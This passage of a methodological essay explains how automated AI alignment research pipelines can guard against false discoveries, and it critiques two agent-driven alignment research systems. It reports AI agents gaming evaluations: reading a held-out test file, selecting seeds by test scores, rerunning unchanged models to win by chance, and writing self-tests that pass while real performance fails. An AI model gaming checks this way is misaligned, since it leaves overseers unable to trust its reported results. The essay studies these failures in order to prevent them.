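False leads are more dangerous when a change can do harm that the selection score doesn't measure. A pipeline that optimises refusals might keep a change that doesn't improve them and also makes the model less honest, then build 50 further ideas on it. The case for tolerating false leads therefore applies to changes the team can still undo.

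It also applies only until someone reports the result. In the example with 200 ideas, the first test left 8 real improvements and 9.5 false ones. If the team retrained each of these and ran an independent test with the same power and threshold, about 6.4 real improvements and 0.5 false ones would remain.

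## Guard an automated research pipeline against false discoveries

A pipeline can follow weak leads while it searches, as long as a separate, stricter test decides which ideas the team reports. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to fuzz testing, in which a program feeds unusual inputs to other software to find bugs. The amount of code each input reaches guides the search, but only a crash or a failed safety check counts as a bug. In an alignment pipeline, scores on the selection set can guide the agents, while new training runs and sealed test items decide what counts as an improvement.

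### Prepare before the search

The team first needs to know how much its baseline varies. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built a pipeline in which a language model tunes the training of neural networks that steer simulated spacecraft. They trained a default configuration with ten seeds to measure the noise. On a rendezvous task, this configuration left the spacecraft 4.04 metres from its target on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres.

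No-op controls test the rest of the procedure. The team adds changes that should do nothing, such as renaming a variable, and the pipeline trains, scores and ranks them like any other idea. In the budget worked out below, each no-op has about a 2.5% chance of passing the screen, so three or more out of 20 should pass only about 1% of the time. If that happens, the scores are probably noisier than estimated from the baseline runs, or some candidates are getting extra attempts.

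The software that launches the runs should log every attempt, because the number of attempts determines how strict the final test has to be. If the agents kept the log themselves, they could try ten seeds and record only one. Jain and Linares keep one log of completed runs and another of every proposal, including invalid and failed ones.

An automated pipeline should fix each hypothesis before its result arrives. In the spacecraft pipeline, the agent has to write down what it expects to happen, why, and which numerical result would count as failure. The Discovery Certification Protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further, requiring the team to register the model, tools, budget, baseline, stopping rule and statistical analysis before a final audit. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if the team never finishes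 it, so a team that abandons a disappointing audit has less of that budget left for another try.

### Screen cheaply, then retrain the short list

Suppose agents propose 200 ideas, of which 10 work, each with an effect of 2σ. The pipeline trains each idea once and keeps the ten with the best scores. The cutoff falls about 1.95σ above the baseline's average. About 52% of the real ideas and 2.5% of the worthless ones score above it, so the short list contains about five of the ten real ideas and five worthless ones.

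The team then trains the ten ideas again with fresh seeds, along with the baseline. To keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%, it tests each idea at the 0.5% level. This raises z_α in the formula for the number of runs from 1.96 to 2.81. For 80% power,

n = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)²/2² ≈ 6.7,

so the team needs seven runs per arm. A t-test that estimates σ from only the two arms it compares needs nine. If σ is plausibly the same in all eleven arms, the team can pool their variation, and seven runs per arm then give almost exactly 80% power.

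Sharing one baseline across all ten comparisons takes 77 runs, instead of 140 with ten separate baselines. Extra baseline runs make every comparison more precise. With five runs of each idea and 15 of the baseline, the team needs only 65 runs and has about 82% power with a pooled σ. The baseline runs that measured the noise can count towards the 15, because the screen ranked the ideas against each other without using the baseline's score. However, if the shared baseline runs score low by chance, all ten ideas look better at once.

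The team tried 200 ideas but has to correct for only the ten it retested, because the confirmation runs are new. Luck in the screening runs helped determine which ideas were retested, but it can't affect the new scores. If the team included the screening runs in the final averages, that luck would inflate them, and correcting for ten ideas would not be enough.

A longer shortlist keeps more of the ideas that really work. The table uses the same formula, with the same number of runs in every arm and 80% power.

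| Ideas retrained | Real ideas among them | Runs per arm | Total runs, including the screen | Real ideas confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7 | 277 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 8 | 368 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 8.5 | 9 | 569 | 6.8 |
| All 200, no screen | 10 | 11 | 2,211 | 8.0 |

Retraining 20 ideas instead of 10 takes 91 more runs and finds 1.5 more real improvements. Retraining 40 instead of 20 takes another 201 runs and finds 1.2 more. Screening every idea twice would be a worse use of compute than doubling the short list. It would put 7.4 real improvements on a short list of ten, but would take 200 extra runs.

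Assuming effects of 2σ is optimistic. If the real effects were 1σ, only about two of the ten real ideas would reach a short list of ten, and confirming them would take 27 runs per arm. A pipeline will miss most small gains unless it reduces σ.

### Open the sealed test once

The team should score the retrained models on a held-out set that neither the agents nor the researchers have used, waiting until the last run has finished to score them all together. If anyone then uses the results to revise an idea, that set has become a selection set, and the revised idea needs to be tested on a new held-out set.

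Instructions alone won't keep agents away from the sealed items. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write model-training programs and gave it the location of the held-out file. With an ordinary prompt, none of the 50 programs for each dataset tried to read the file. With a prompt that rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read it. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in an environment without the file, none could read it. Removing the file doesn't protect public benchmarks, which a program may be able to load from a software library.

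If an idea passes, the team should then test it on another base model or dataset. The team should choose this second setting before seeing the first result, or it may look for one in which the idea works. If the gain disappears, the first result may still be correct, but the claim must be limited to the original setting.

### Correct for the number of ideas

Suppose the ten retrained ideas all score better than the baseline, with p-values of 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0058, 0.0068, 0.012, 0.031, 0.09, 0.27, 0.51 and 0.83. Six are below 0.05, but that threshold doesn't account for the number of tests. The table gives the thresholds that three common corrections set for the six smallest p-values.

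| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.0019 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.0058 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.0068 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| **Ideas accepted** | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Bonferroni's method divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of one or more false discoveries at or below 5%, however the tests are related, so the method remains valid when tests share a baseline.

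Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never accepts fewer ideas. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Bonferroni's simpler threshold is convenient for planning the number of runs, but Holm's method is better for the analysis.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/10, and accepts the k ideas with the smallest p-values. On average, at most 5% of the accepted ideas will be false discoveries. The standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline usually meet this condition.

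A team that may deploy any accepted idea should prefer Holm's method. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a pipeline that tests every accepted idea again, since a few false ones then lead only to extra runs.

When the relation between the tests is unknown, the team can use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 when an idea is worthless, so a large e-value is evidence that the idea works. The eBH method accepts the k ideas with the largest e-values if each is at least (number of ideas)/(k × α). With ten ideas and an α of 5%, accepting one idea requires an e-value of at least 200, and accepting five requires at least 40 for each.

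This robustness means missing some true discoveries. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in the behaviour of other models. Without false discovery control, between 40% and 95% of the patterns that the search methods reported were false. When they used half of each method's queries to search and half to test the results with eBH, the false discovery rate fell to about the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries also fell by 36% on average.

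All these corrections assume that the p-values or e-values are valid. Sargsyan found that a t-test that treats overlapping cross-validation splits as independent gave false positives 37% of the time instead of 5%. In a small case study, three results from that test passed a strict correction, but a valid test on separate data confirmed none of them.

### When ideas keep arriving

A pipeline that runs for months never has a complete list of p-values to rank. It could apply Holm's method to each batch of ten, but the chance of at least one false discovery would grow with every batch. After 12 batches of worthless ideas, that chance could be as high as 46%.

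Online false-discovery control treats the significance level as a budget. Sargsyan built one such method, LORD, into a research pipeline. It starts with a small budget W₀, spends part of it on each test, and earns more whenever it makes a discovery. The threshold for test number t is

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t − τ) over earlier discoveries),

where α is the target false discovery rate, τ is the number of the test that produced an earlier discovery, and the γ values are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. Because the γ values shrink, a recent discovery raises the threshold more than an old one. In one of Sargsyan's examples, the threshold is 0.00027 for the first test, rises to 0.0025 after a discovery, and is down to 0.0006 one test later.

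In a simulation with 2,000 ideas, of which 200 worked, testing each at the 5% level found about 128 of the working ideas, but 41% of its discoveries were false. LORD cut the false discovery rate to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but found only about 58 of the working ideas.

LORD's thresholds are hard to meet when each observation is a training run. In another of Sargsyan's examples, the threshold fell from 0.0013 for the first test to 0.00017 for the fifth, with no discoveries in between. Even by the more optimistic normal formula, detecting a 2σ effect would take nine runs per arm at the first test and eleven at the fifth. The longer a pipeline goes without a discovery, the stronger the evidence it needs, so the team should send it only ideas that have already passed a screen.

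LORD's guarantee also requires that the p-value of a worthless idea doesn't depend on earlier decisions. Sargsyan therefore assigns each idea its own part of the test data in advance. With 50 ideas, each gets only a fiftieth of the items. For training runs, the team needs new seeds for each idea and, strictly speaking, new baseline runs, because reusing one unlucky baseline would affect every later decision.

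### Stop when the evidence is strong enough

Anytime-valid tests let a pipeline check the evidence after every observation and stop at any point. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own instructions. The agent's current and changed versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

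The test works like a series of bets. It starts with 1 unit of money and, on each question where the two versions differ, bets half of its current total that the changed version will win. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, or ten if there is one loss. If the change is no better, the bets don't make money on average, so the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

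ZayxShawn compared PACE with a simple rule that keeps any change with a higher score, using small Qwen models and a selection set of 40 questions. When no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers, the simple rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no benefit in a separate check. PACE kept at most one change in three runs of each model. When the starting instructions contained a harmful line that the agent could remove, PACE accepted the removal and no other change in all five runs. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. With a milder version of the harmful line, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18.

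PACE can miss small improvements no matter how many questions the team adds. With a stake of one half, the money grows over time only if the changed version wins more than 63% of the questions on which the versions differ. A version that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but the bets on it usually lose money. With a smaller stake, PACE would detect this improvement but take longer to confirm a large one.

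The 5% guarantee applies to each change separately. If agents propose 200 worthless changes, PACE may accept up to ten on average. The guarantee also accounts only for chance variation across questions, since nobody retrains the model between questions.

A team could place the same bets on training runs, with each bet comparing a new run of the method with a new run of the baseline. A method with a 2σ effect wins about 92% of such pairs, so reaching the threshold of 20 would typically take nine or ten pairs, and reaching the threshold of 200 needed for ten ideas would take about 17. The t-test needs six and nine runs per arm for the same two error rates. The bets take more runs, but they don't require an estimate of σ or normally distributed results, and the team can stop at any time.

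### When ideas depend on earlier results

The guarantees described so far assume that nobody used the test data to choose the idea. A pipeline breaks this assumption if it shows an agent its scores on a test set and then tests the agent's next idea on the same set. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this dependence from two other sources of error, picking the best of several candidates and testing many times. Bonferroni's method can correct for those two, but not for testing an idea on data that shaped it.

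Testing an idea on fresh data restores all the statistical guarantees, even if the idea came from earlier failures. This helps a team that retrains its models, because an agent can't tailor an idea to random variation in training runs that haven't happened yet. The remaining risk comes from data the pipeline reuses, mainly test items and baseline runs.

Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE for keeping one test set throughout a search. The agent learns only which candidate the method accepted, if any. Each possible history of decisions leads to a particular next set of candidates, so the method can count the histories and divide the error budget among all of them. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, there are

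(t − 1 choose p) × K^p

possible histories. In round 100, after three acceptances and with eight candidates per round, that is about 80 million. With their other allowances for the number of rounds and candidates, a candidate then needs a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. On a test with 2,000 items, it would have to win at least 52 items without losing any, which is a gain of 2.6 percentage points.

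One experiment compared several rules for accepting changes in a search for better programs to classify forest types from map data. Each search lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and was repeated with 30 seeds. A separate set of 50,000 examples showed which accepted changes were real improvements. The table gives the results with a test set of 2,000 items.

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False ones in all 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
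|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in the round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The rule with 75 false acceptances reached the same final accuracy as the one with none. This agrees with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter acceptance rules didn't improve a search. But with the strict rule, the team can believe each change it reports.

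The gap between REUSE and Bonferroni is harder to explain. With eight candidates per round, REUSE sets a looser threshold than Bonferroni only in the first few rounds and a much stricter one later, so its early acceptances may have mattered most. With 10,000 test items, Bonferroni gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19, so a larger test set removed most of the difference.

### Limit what the agents learn from each test

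Restricting feedback slows overfitting because an agent can adapt only to the feedback it receives. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard for machine learning competitions that publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. This hides small gains that come from luck.

The Ladder protects less well when many participants use the same test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten agents work in parallel, each with its own feedback, the team should plan for about ten times as many items as for one agent. Halving the allowed error requires about eight times as many items.

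In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that learned only whether they had beaten the record did at least as well on all eight tasks as agents that saw full scores. Limiting feedback this way also lets the team calculate a margin of error. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback. Allowing for all of them, with 5,000 test items, gives a margin of 4.7 points around the final score, compared with 2.4 points around the first score. For classification tasks with high accuracy, a sharper calculation roughly halves these margins.

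They also tested for overfitting by flagging any result that a fresh agent couldn't reproduce from a description of at most 128 tokens. In the runs where agents had direct access to the selection data, this check caught all 38 badly overfitted results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. The evidence for this check is experimental, because its mathematical guarantee is weak. Even for a 32-token description, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, the guarantee allows an error of about 20 percentage points.

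*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the data the analyst can see with the same result on held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the visible result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and uses up part of a limited budget. The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data as long as the ideas don't overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted ideas Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The budget would therefore run out much sooner with a few hundred safety scenarios than with the large datasets considered in the theory.

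An accept-or-reject audit is useful when agents write their own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let language models write and revise programs that play Atari games, along with tests of those programs. GPT-5.5's final Pong program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but lost every point of the real game. Their remedy, SEAL, runs the old and new programs on hidden games and rejects the new one if it does clearly worse. The agent receives only the verdict, and after a rejection it must continue from the old program and the old tests.

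All six models tested ended with higher average scores in the game Breakout with SEAL than without protection. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 30.0 instead of 7.9. Each model had only three seeds, though, and some results varied widely. Doubao's average rose from 19.1 to 35.1, but its scores with SEAL spanned 52 points.

SEAL can reject a program that is clearly worse, but it can't confirm an improvement, because it accepts any program that isn't much worse than the last. If it allowed a 5% loss each time, ten such losses in a row would lower the score by about 40%, so a safety team using this kind of audit should also compare each new version with the original model.

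Some teams want a reliable score for whatever their search produced, without testing whether each idea works. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called SIREN, which starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of unused test items. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It then averages the results over the splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for luck in both the weighting and the scores.

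SIREN's default setting makes its result easy to misread. If one candidate scores 80% and another 70%, the weights are about 52% and 48%, so the reported score is close to the average of the short list. This is the score to expect if a team picks from the list almost at random. A team that deploys the top candidate should use a setting that gives that candidate more of the weight. SIREN's interval also assumes many test items and a short list chosen without using those items. It doesn't cover training noise, since SIREN never retrains a candidate.

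### Checks in working pipelines

The spacecraft pipeline of Jain and Linares applies several of these safeguards. After the search, it retrains the leading configurations with fresh seeds and reports each one's average instead of the best single run. It accepts a configuration only if that average beats the baseline by at least 2σ and every run satisfies any safety constraint.

On the rendezvous task, the agent's best run missed the target by 0.094 metres. The configuration that did best when retrained averaged 0.101 metres over ten new seeds, an improvement of about 15σ on the baseline. Retraining made more difference on a docking task, where lower scores are better. Without it, the team would have chosen the configuration with the best single run, 0.33, which averaged 0.61 with new seeds, over another that averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

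With ten runs per arm, the 2σ rule is much stricter than an ordinary significance test, because a difference of 2σ is about 4.5 standard errors. A real effect of 1σ would pass only about 1% of the time, and one of exactly 2σ would pass half the time. The rule is sensible if only large gains are worth having, but an alignment team that would adopt a 1σ improvement should use a confidence interval instead.

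Passing the rule also means little if the baseline is weak. A random search over the same settings reached 0.635 metres on the rendezvous task, which is 13σ better than the baseline, although Jain and Linares didn't retrain that configuration. The agent's 15σ gain is real, but it doesn't show that the agent's reasoning was necessary. On the docking task, however, random search found no acceptable policy in 24 attempts. The procedure also requires fresh seeds but not fresh test conditions. Jain and Linares ran only one search per task, so their results don't show how often the agent would succeed.

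The Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether the research was necessary to reach the result. It first requires the lower confidence limit of the gain on sealed data to exceed a minimum the team registered. It then gives fresh agents the same starting information and budget, but none of the earlier experiments or their results. If any fresh agent reaches the same score, the result cannot be certified as a discovery that depended on the research. An optional third step compares agents that receive true experimental results with agents that receive uninformative messages.

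Ning and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which an agent had to find how four choices affect a machine learning program's performance. None of 96 fresh agents matched the original score on either task. At 99% confidence, a fresh agent's chance of success is below 4.7%. When new agents could run experiments again, they reached the target in 9 of 30 attempts on one task and 16 of 30 on the other, so the original success was partly luck even though that agent could run experiments.

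This audit is expensive, and its second step does not test whether an alignment method works. An idea that any agent could have proposed at the start is just as useful if it makes models safer. An alignment team with a limited budget should therefore prioritize the sealed test and fresh training runs, and repeat the agents' search only if it wants to make a claim about the pipeline.

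## Two automated alignment research systems examined

In 2026, Anthropic published two systems in which teams of AI agents do alignment research. In both, long searches ended in large gains. How much to trust each gain depends on what the researchers repeated, which scores guided the selection, and which tests they held back.

### April: learning from a weaker teacher

The April system worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat responses was better. The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR):

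PGR = (student's score − teacher's score)/(score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use.

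The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores came from the same test set that produced the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a selection set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

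Picking seeds this way inflates the score and also lets some information about the correct labels into the training, because the test scores depend on those labels. The task forbids training on correct labels, and a developer who had only the weak labels couldn't repeat the step. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used seeds legitimately by training 16 models and combining their predictions, without using test scores to choose between them. A fair comparison would let the older methods combine 16 models too.

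PGR also magnifies noise, because it divides by the accuracy gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and that student scores 80%, a σ of 2 points in accuracy becomes a σ of 0.10 in PGR, and the best of 1,000 equally good attempts would score about 0.32 too high. That is less than half of the agents' 0.74 lead over the human-tuned methods, so the lead is probably real, but 0.97 is probably an overestimate.

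Results on other tasks support this. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. These tests required new training runs on tasks that the search hadn't optimised, so lucky seeds in the original search can't explain the successes. However, the researchers retuned hyperparameters for the new tasks, which may have raised the scores somewhat.

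A trial in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4 was less successful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and the true gain may be smaller still because this configuration was the best of those tried. The trial provides little evidence about the 0.97 method, because Wen and colleagues identify the tested idea as one with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective.

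The paper gives no results from retraining the 0.97 method with fresh seeds on the chat task. Six new runs of that method and six of the best human-tuned one, scored once on new chat data, would be enough to detect a lead of 0.2 if σ is 0.10. The broader claim that such a team of agents can find a method this good rests on one search, because the nine agents shared their findings and so don't count as nine independent searches.

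### August: ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten separate problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

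For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a small model with each method for about 30 minutes, then saw its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The total score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

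This design had several safeguards that the April system lacked. Before each training run, the agent wrote a description of its method, and the software froze it so that nobody could later change it to fit the result. For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. They also tested selected methods on larger models and with Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another in open-ended conversations and a judge scores the worst behaviour.

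For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The rankings did not use hidden scores, and if the methods had no effect, they would win all ten comparisons about once in 1,000 times. The winner's curse therefore does not undermine the claim that these searches find methods that help.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark as a selection set to choose which leading methods to test further. They did not use the Petri audits of these methods for selection, so the audits are a cleaner test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

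The test on larger models also guards against lucky training runs, because each method has to train a new model. The gains on the hidden benchmark held on models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that the methods work in more than one run, although it doesn't show how much of each gain on the original model was luck.

The appendices describe retraining one winner from its source code, in a side experiment on a single benchmark. They give no results from retraining any of the ten main winners on its original model with fresh seeds. The description of the winning deception method specifies seed 42, so rerunning it as written would reuse that seed. Retraining each of the ten winners with ten fresh seeds would take 100 runs, about 6% of the number used in the search.

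The Petri audits also suggest that the exact ranking at the top meant little. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, each with a margin of about 0.6. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order.

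Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may limit further gains, or that gains continue too slowly for this experiment to detect. The winner's curse is another possible explanation. The margins come from 100 audits of each method and don't include training noise, so deciding between these explanations requires retraining the methods.

### The comparison with human researchers

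For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues call the agents' figure "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas they trained each human idea with three seeds.

The best human idea's score is also a maximum, but it is much less inflated. If seven equally good ideas each get three runs, the best average will be about 0.8σ too high, compared with about 2.65σ for the best of 150 single runs.

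The table uses scores from the charts in the first release. The human column gives the highest safety score among the human ideas, including those that failed the capability check. The last column gives the σ at which the luckiest of the agents' methods would be expected to lead by the reported amount, assuming every method they tried was only as good as that human idea.

| Failure | Methods tried | Agents' best (% of headroom) | Best human idea (%) | σ needed for luck alone (points) |
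|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96 | 0 | 44 |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79 | 15 | 24 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60 | 0 | 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67 | 10 | 21 |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| Deception | 163 | 82 | 68 | 5 |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26 | 12 | 5 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the first four leads, but it could explain much of the lead on sycophancy. The benchmarks had about 200 items on average. If the untrained model gets half of them right, one standard error is about 3.5 points of accuracy, or 7 points of headroom.

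The geometric mean makes this worse because it is very sensitive to the weakest benchmark. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% and 33% of the headroom on two benchmarks, so its total of 26% implies only about 8% on the third. Gaining 7 points on that third benchmark by luck would raise the total from 26% to 32%. On deception, where the method must have done well on every benchmark, a similar calculation gives only about 2 points of evaluation noise in the total. Luck could explain the lead on deception only if training noise were considerably larger than that.

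For the three closest comparisons, the team could train the winning method and the best human idea ten times each. If σ is 5 points, nine runs per arm would be enough to detect a true lead of 7 points, half of the reported lead on deception or sycophancy. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so even a confirmed lead would be one that methods refined over many attempts held over first drafts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either.

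Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, 26 were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One lucky rerun of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard. Rerunning a method is good practice if the team averages all the scores, so the software could recognise unchanged submissions and rank them by their average.

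### Results that rest on single searches

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed to find out which ones mattered. The full system closed 23.3% of the headroom within 150 methods. It closed 17.1% without the forum where agents shared results, 20.7% without internet access or a literature review, and 29.4% with the review but without internet access.

Each figure comes from one search, so chance could easily produce both the apparent 6-point loss from removing the forum and the apparent 6-point gain from removing internet access while keeping a review. Chen and colleagues note that repeated searches varied by more than the gaps between conditions. If the standard deviation across searches is 6 points, detecting a 6-point effect takes 17 searches per arm. At Chen and colleagues' price of $4 per agent-hour, those 34 searches would cost up to about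 $33,000 in model use, plus the cost of training.

The evidence is somewhat better for their claim that the training objective matters more than the data. Two sycophancy searches limited to plain supervised fine-tuning peaked at 4.5% and 6.0%. All five of the searches described above that allowed other objectives, including one that added only self-distillation, reached at least 17%. If the restriction made no difference, those two would be the lowest of the seven about one time in 21. This evidence covers only one failure and one model.

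Whole searches were repeated for only one of the main questions, whether human ideas make good starting points.

 

Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began from a human idea and 30 that did not, and found similar results. Thirty searches per group are enough to detect a difference of about 0.7σ, so starting from a human idea could still have a smaller benefit. On jailbreaks, they also ran seven searches in which each of the five agents started from a different human idea, and these did no better than seven unguided searches.

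The April work reached a different conclusion about varied starting points. One team of agents that started in different directions reached the PGR of 0.97, while one team without assigned directions reached a little under three times the human result of 0.23. The August result doesn't refute this, because the tasks and agents differed, but its seven searches per arm are much better evidence than April's one.

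The claim that the methods preserve capability rests on a check that can miss substantial losses. The check rejected a method only if its 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. On the instruction-following test, that requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winners scored lower than the untrained model on this test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant, and a direct test of that difference would reach significance at about 8 to 9 points. These five models therefore probably got worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse, not as showing that capability is unchanged.

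In three further searches, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so no separate audit remained to check the final result. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Luck is unlikely to explain most of that improvement, but the 65% is the best of many noisy scores from one search. Retraining the winner several times and auditing it with new scenarios would show how close it really comes to the released model.

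### Errors that more runs cannot average out

The side experiment with the retrained winner shows a different problem. Its agents had optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the retrained method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark but −12% and 2% on two others. The gain was repeatable, but the model didn't become more resistant to prompt injection in general. More runs would only have made the 71% estimate more precise.

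If a test overstates a method's benefit by b points, the expected squared error of an average over R runs is

b² + σ²/R.

If the bias b is 10 points and σ, the standard deviation between runs, is 5, the typical error is 11.2 points after one run and still 10.0 after 100.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research may contain many such errors that nobody detects, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Developers ultimately need to know how likely it is that their next AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They can't safely find out by giving the system a chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. There are no clear criteria for deciding what this evidence implies, and human judgement on that question is systematically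 flawed.

Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, use arguments that people can't follow, and produce more work than people can carefully review.

Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, so their results are not independent evidence. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, ten results with a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones. Later work eventually exposes the resulting mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was wrong.

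Chen and colleagues reply that research on well-known failures is comparatively safe to automate, because success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. This is a good answer for errors that the benchmarks can reveal. Chen and colleagues had other benchmarks on which to test the prompt-injection method, which is how they discovered that it didn't generalise. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that tasks with clear criteria are easier to supervise.

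People still have to choose the benchmarks and decide whether better scores mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples from each candidate benchmark. Even if all 25 labels are correct, up to 11% of the benchmark's labels could be wrong, at 95% confidence. Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, and conducted and judged the Petri audits. If these models all miss the same problem, more audits by them won't reveal it.

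April's experiments give an example of an error that a held-out test can miss. On the mathematics task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns like this also did well on test problems from a different source, so they kept mathematics and coding out of the main search.

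Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to look for shared errors, but they don't estimate how often undetected errors occur, and many of the current mistakes they cite are easy to catch. A team could check for shared errors by asking people and another developer's model to judge a sample of the audits, and by testing the winning methods on benchmarks that outsiders write after the search has ended.

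## Report the runs so that others can judge the claim

Readers can check a claimed improvement only if the report gives the numbers their calculations need.

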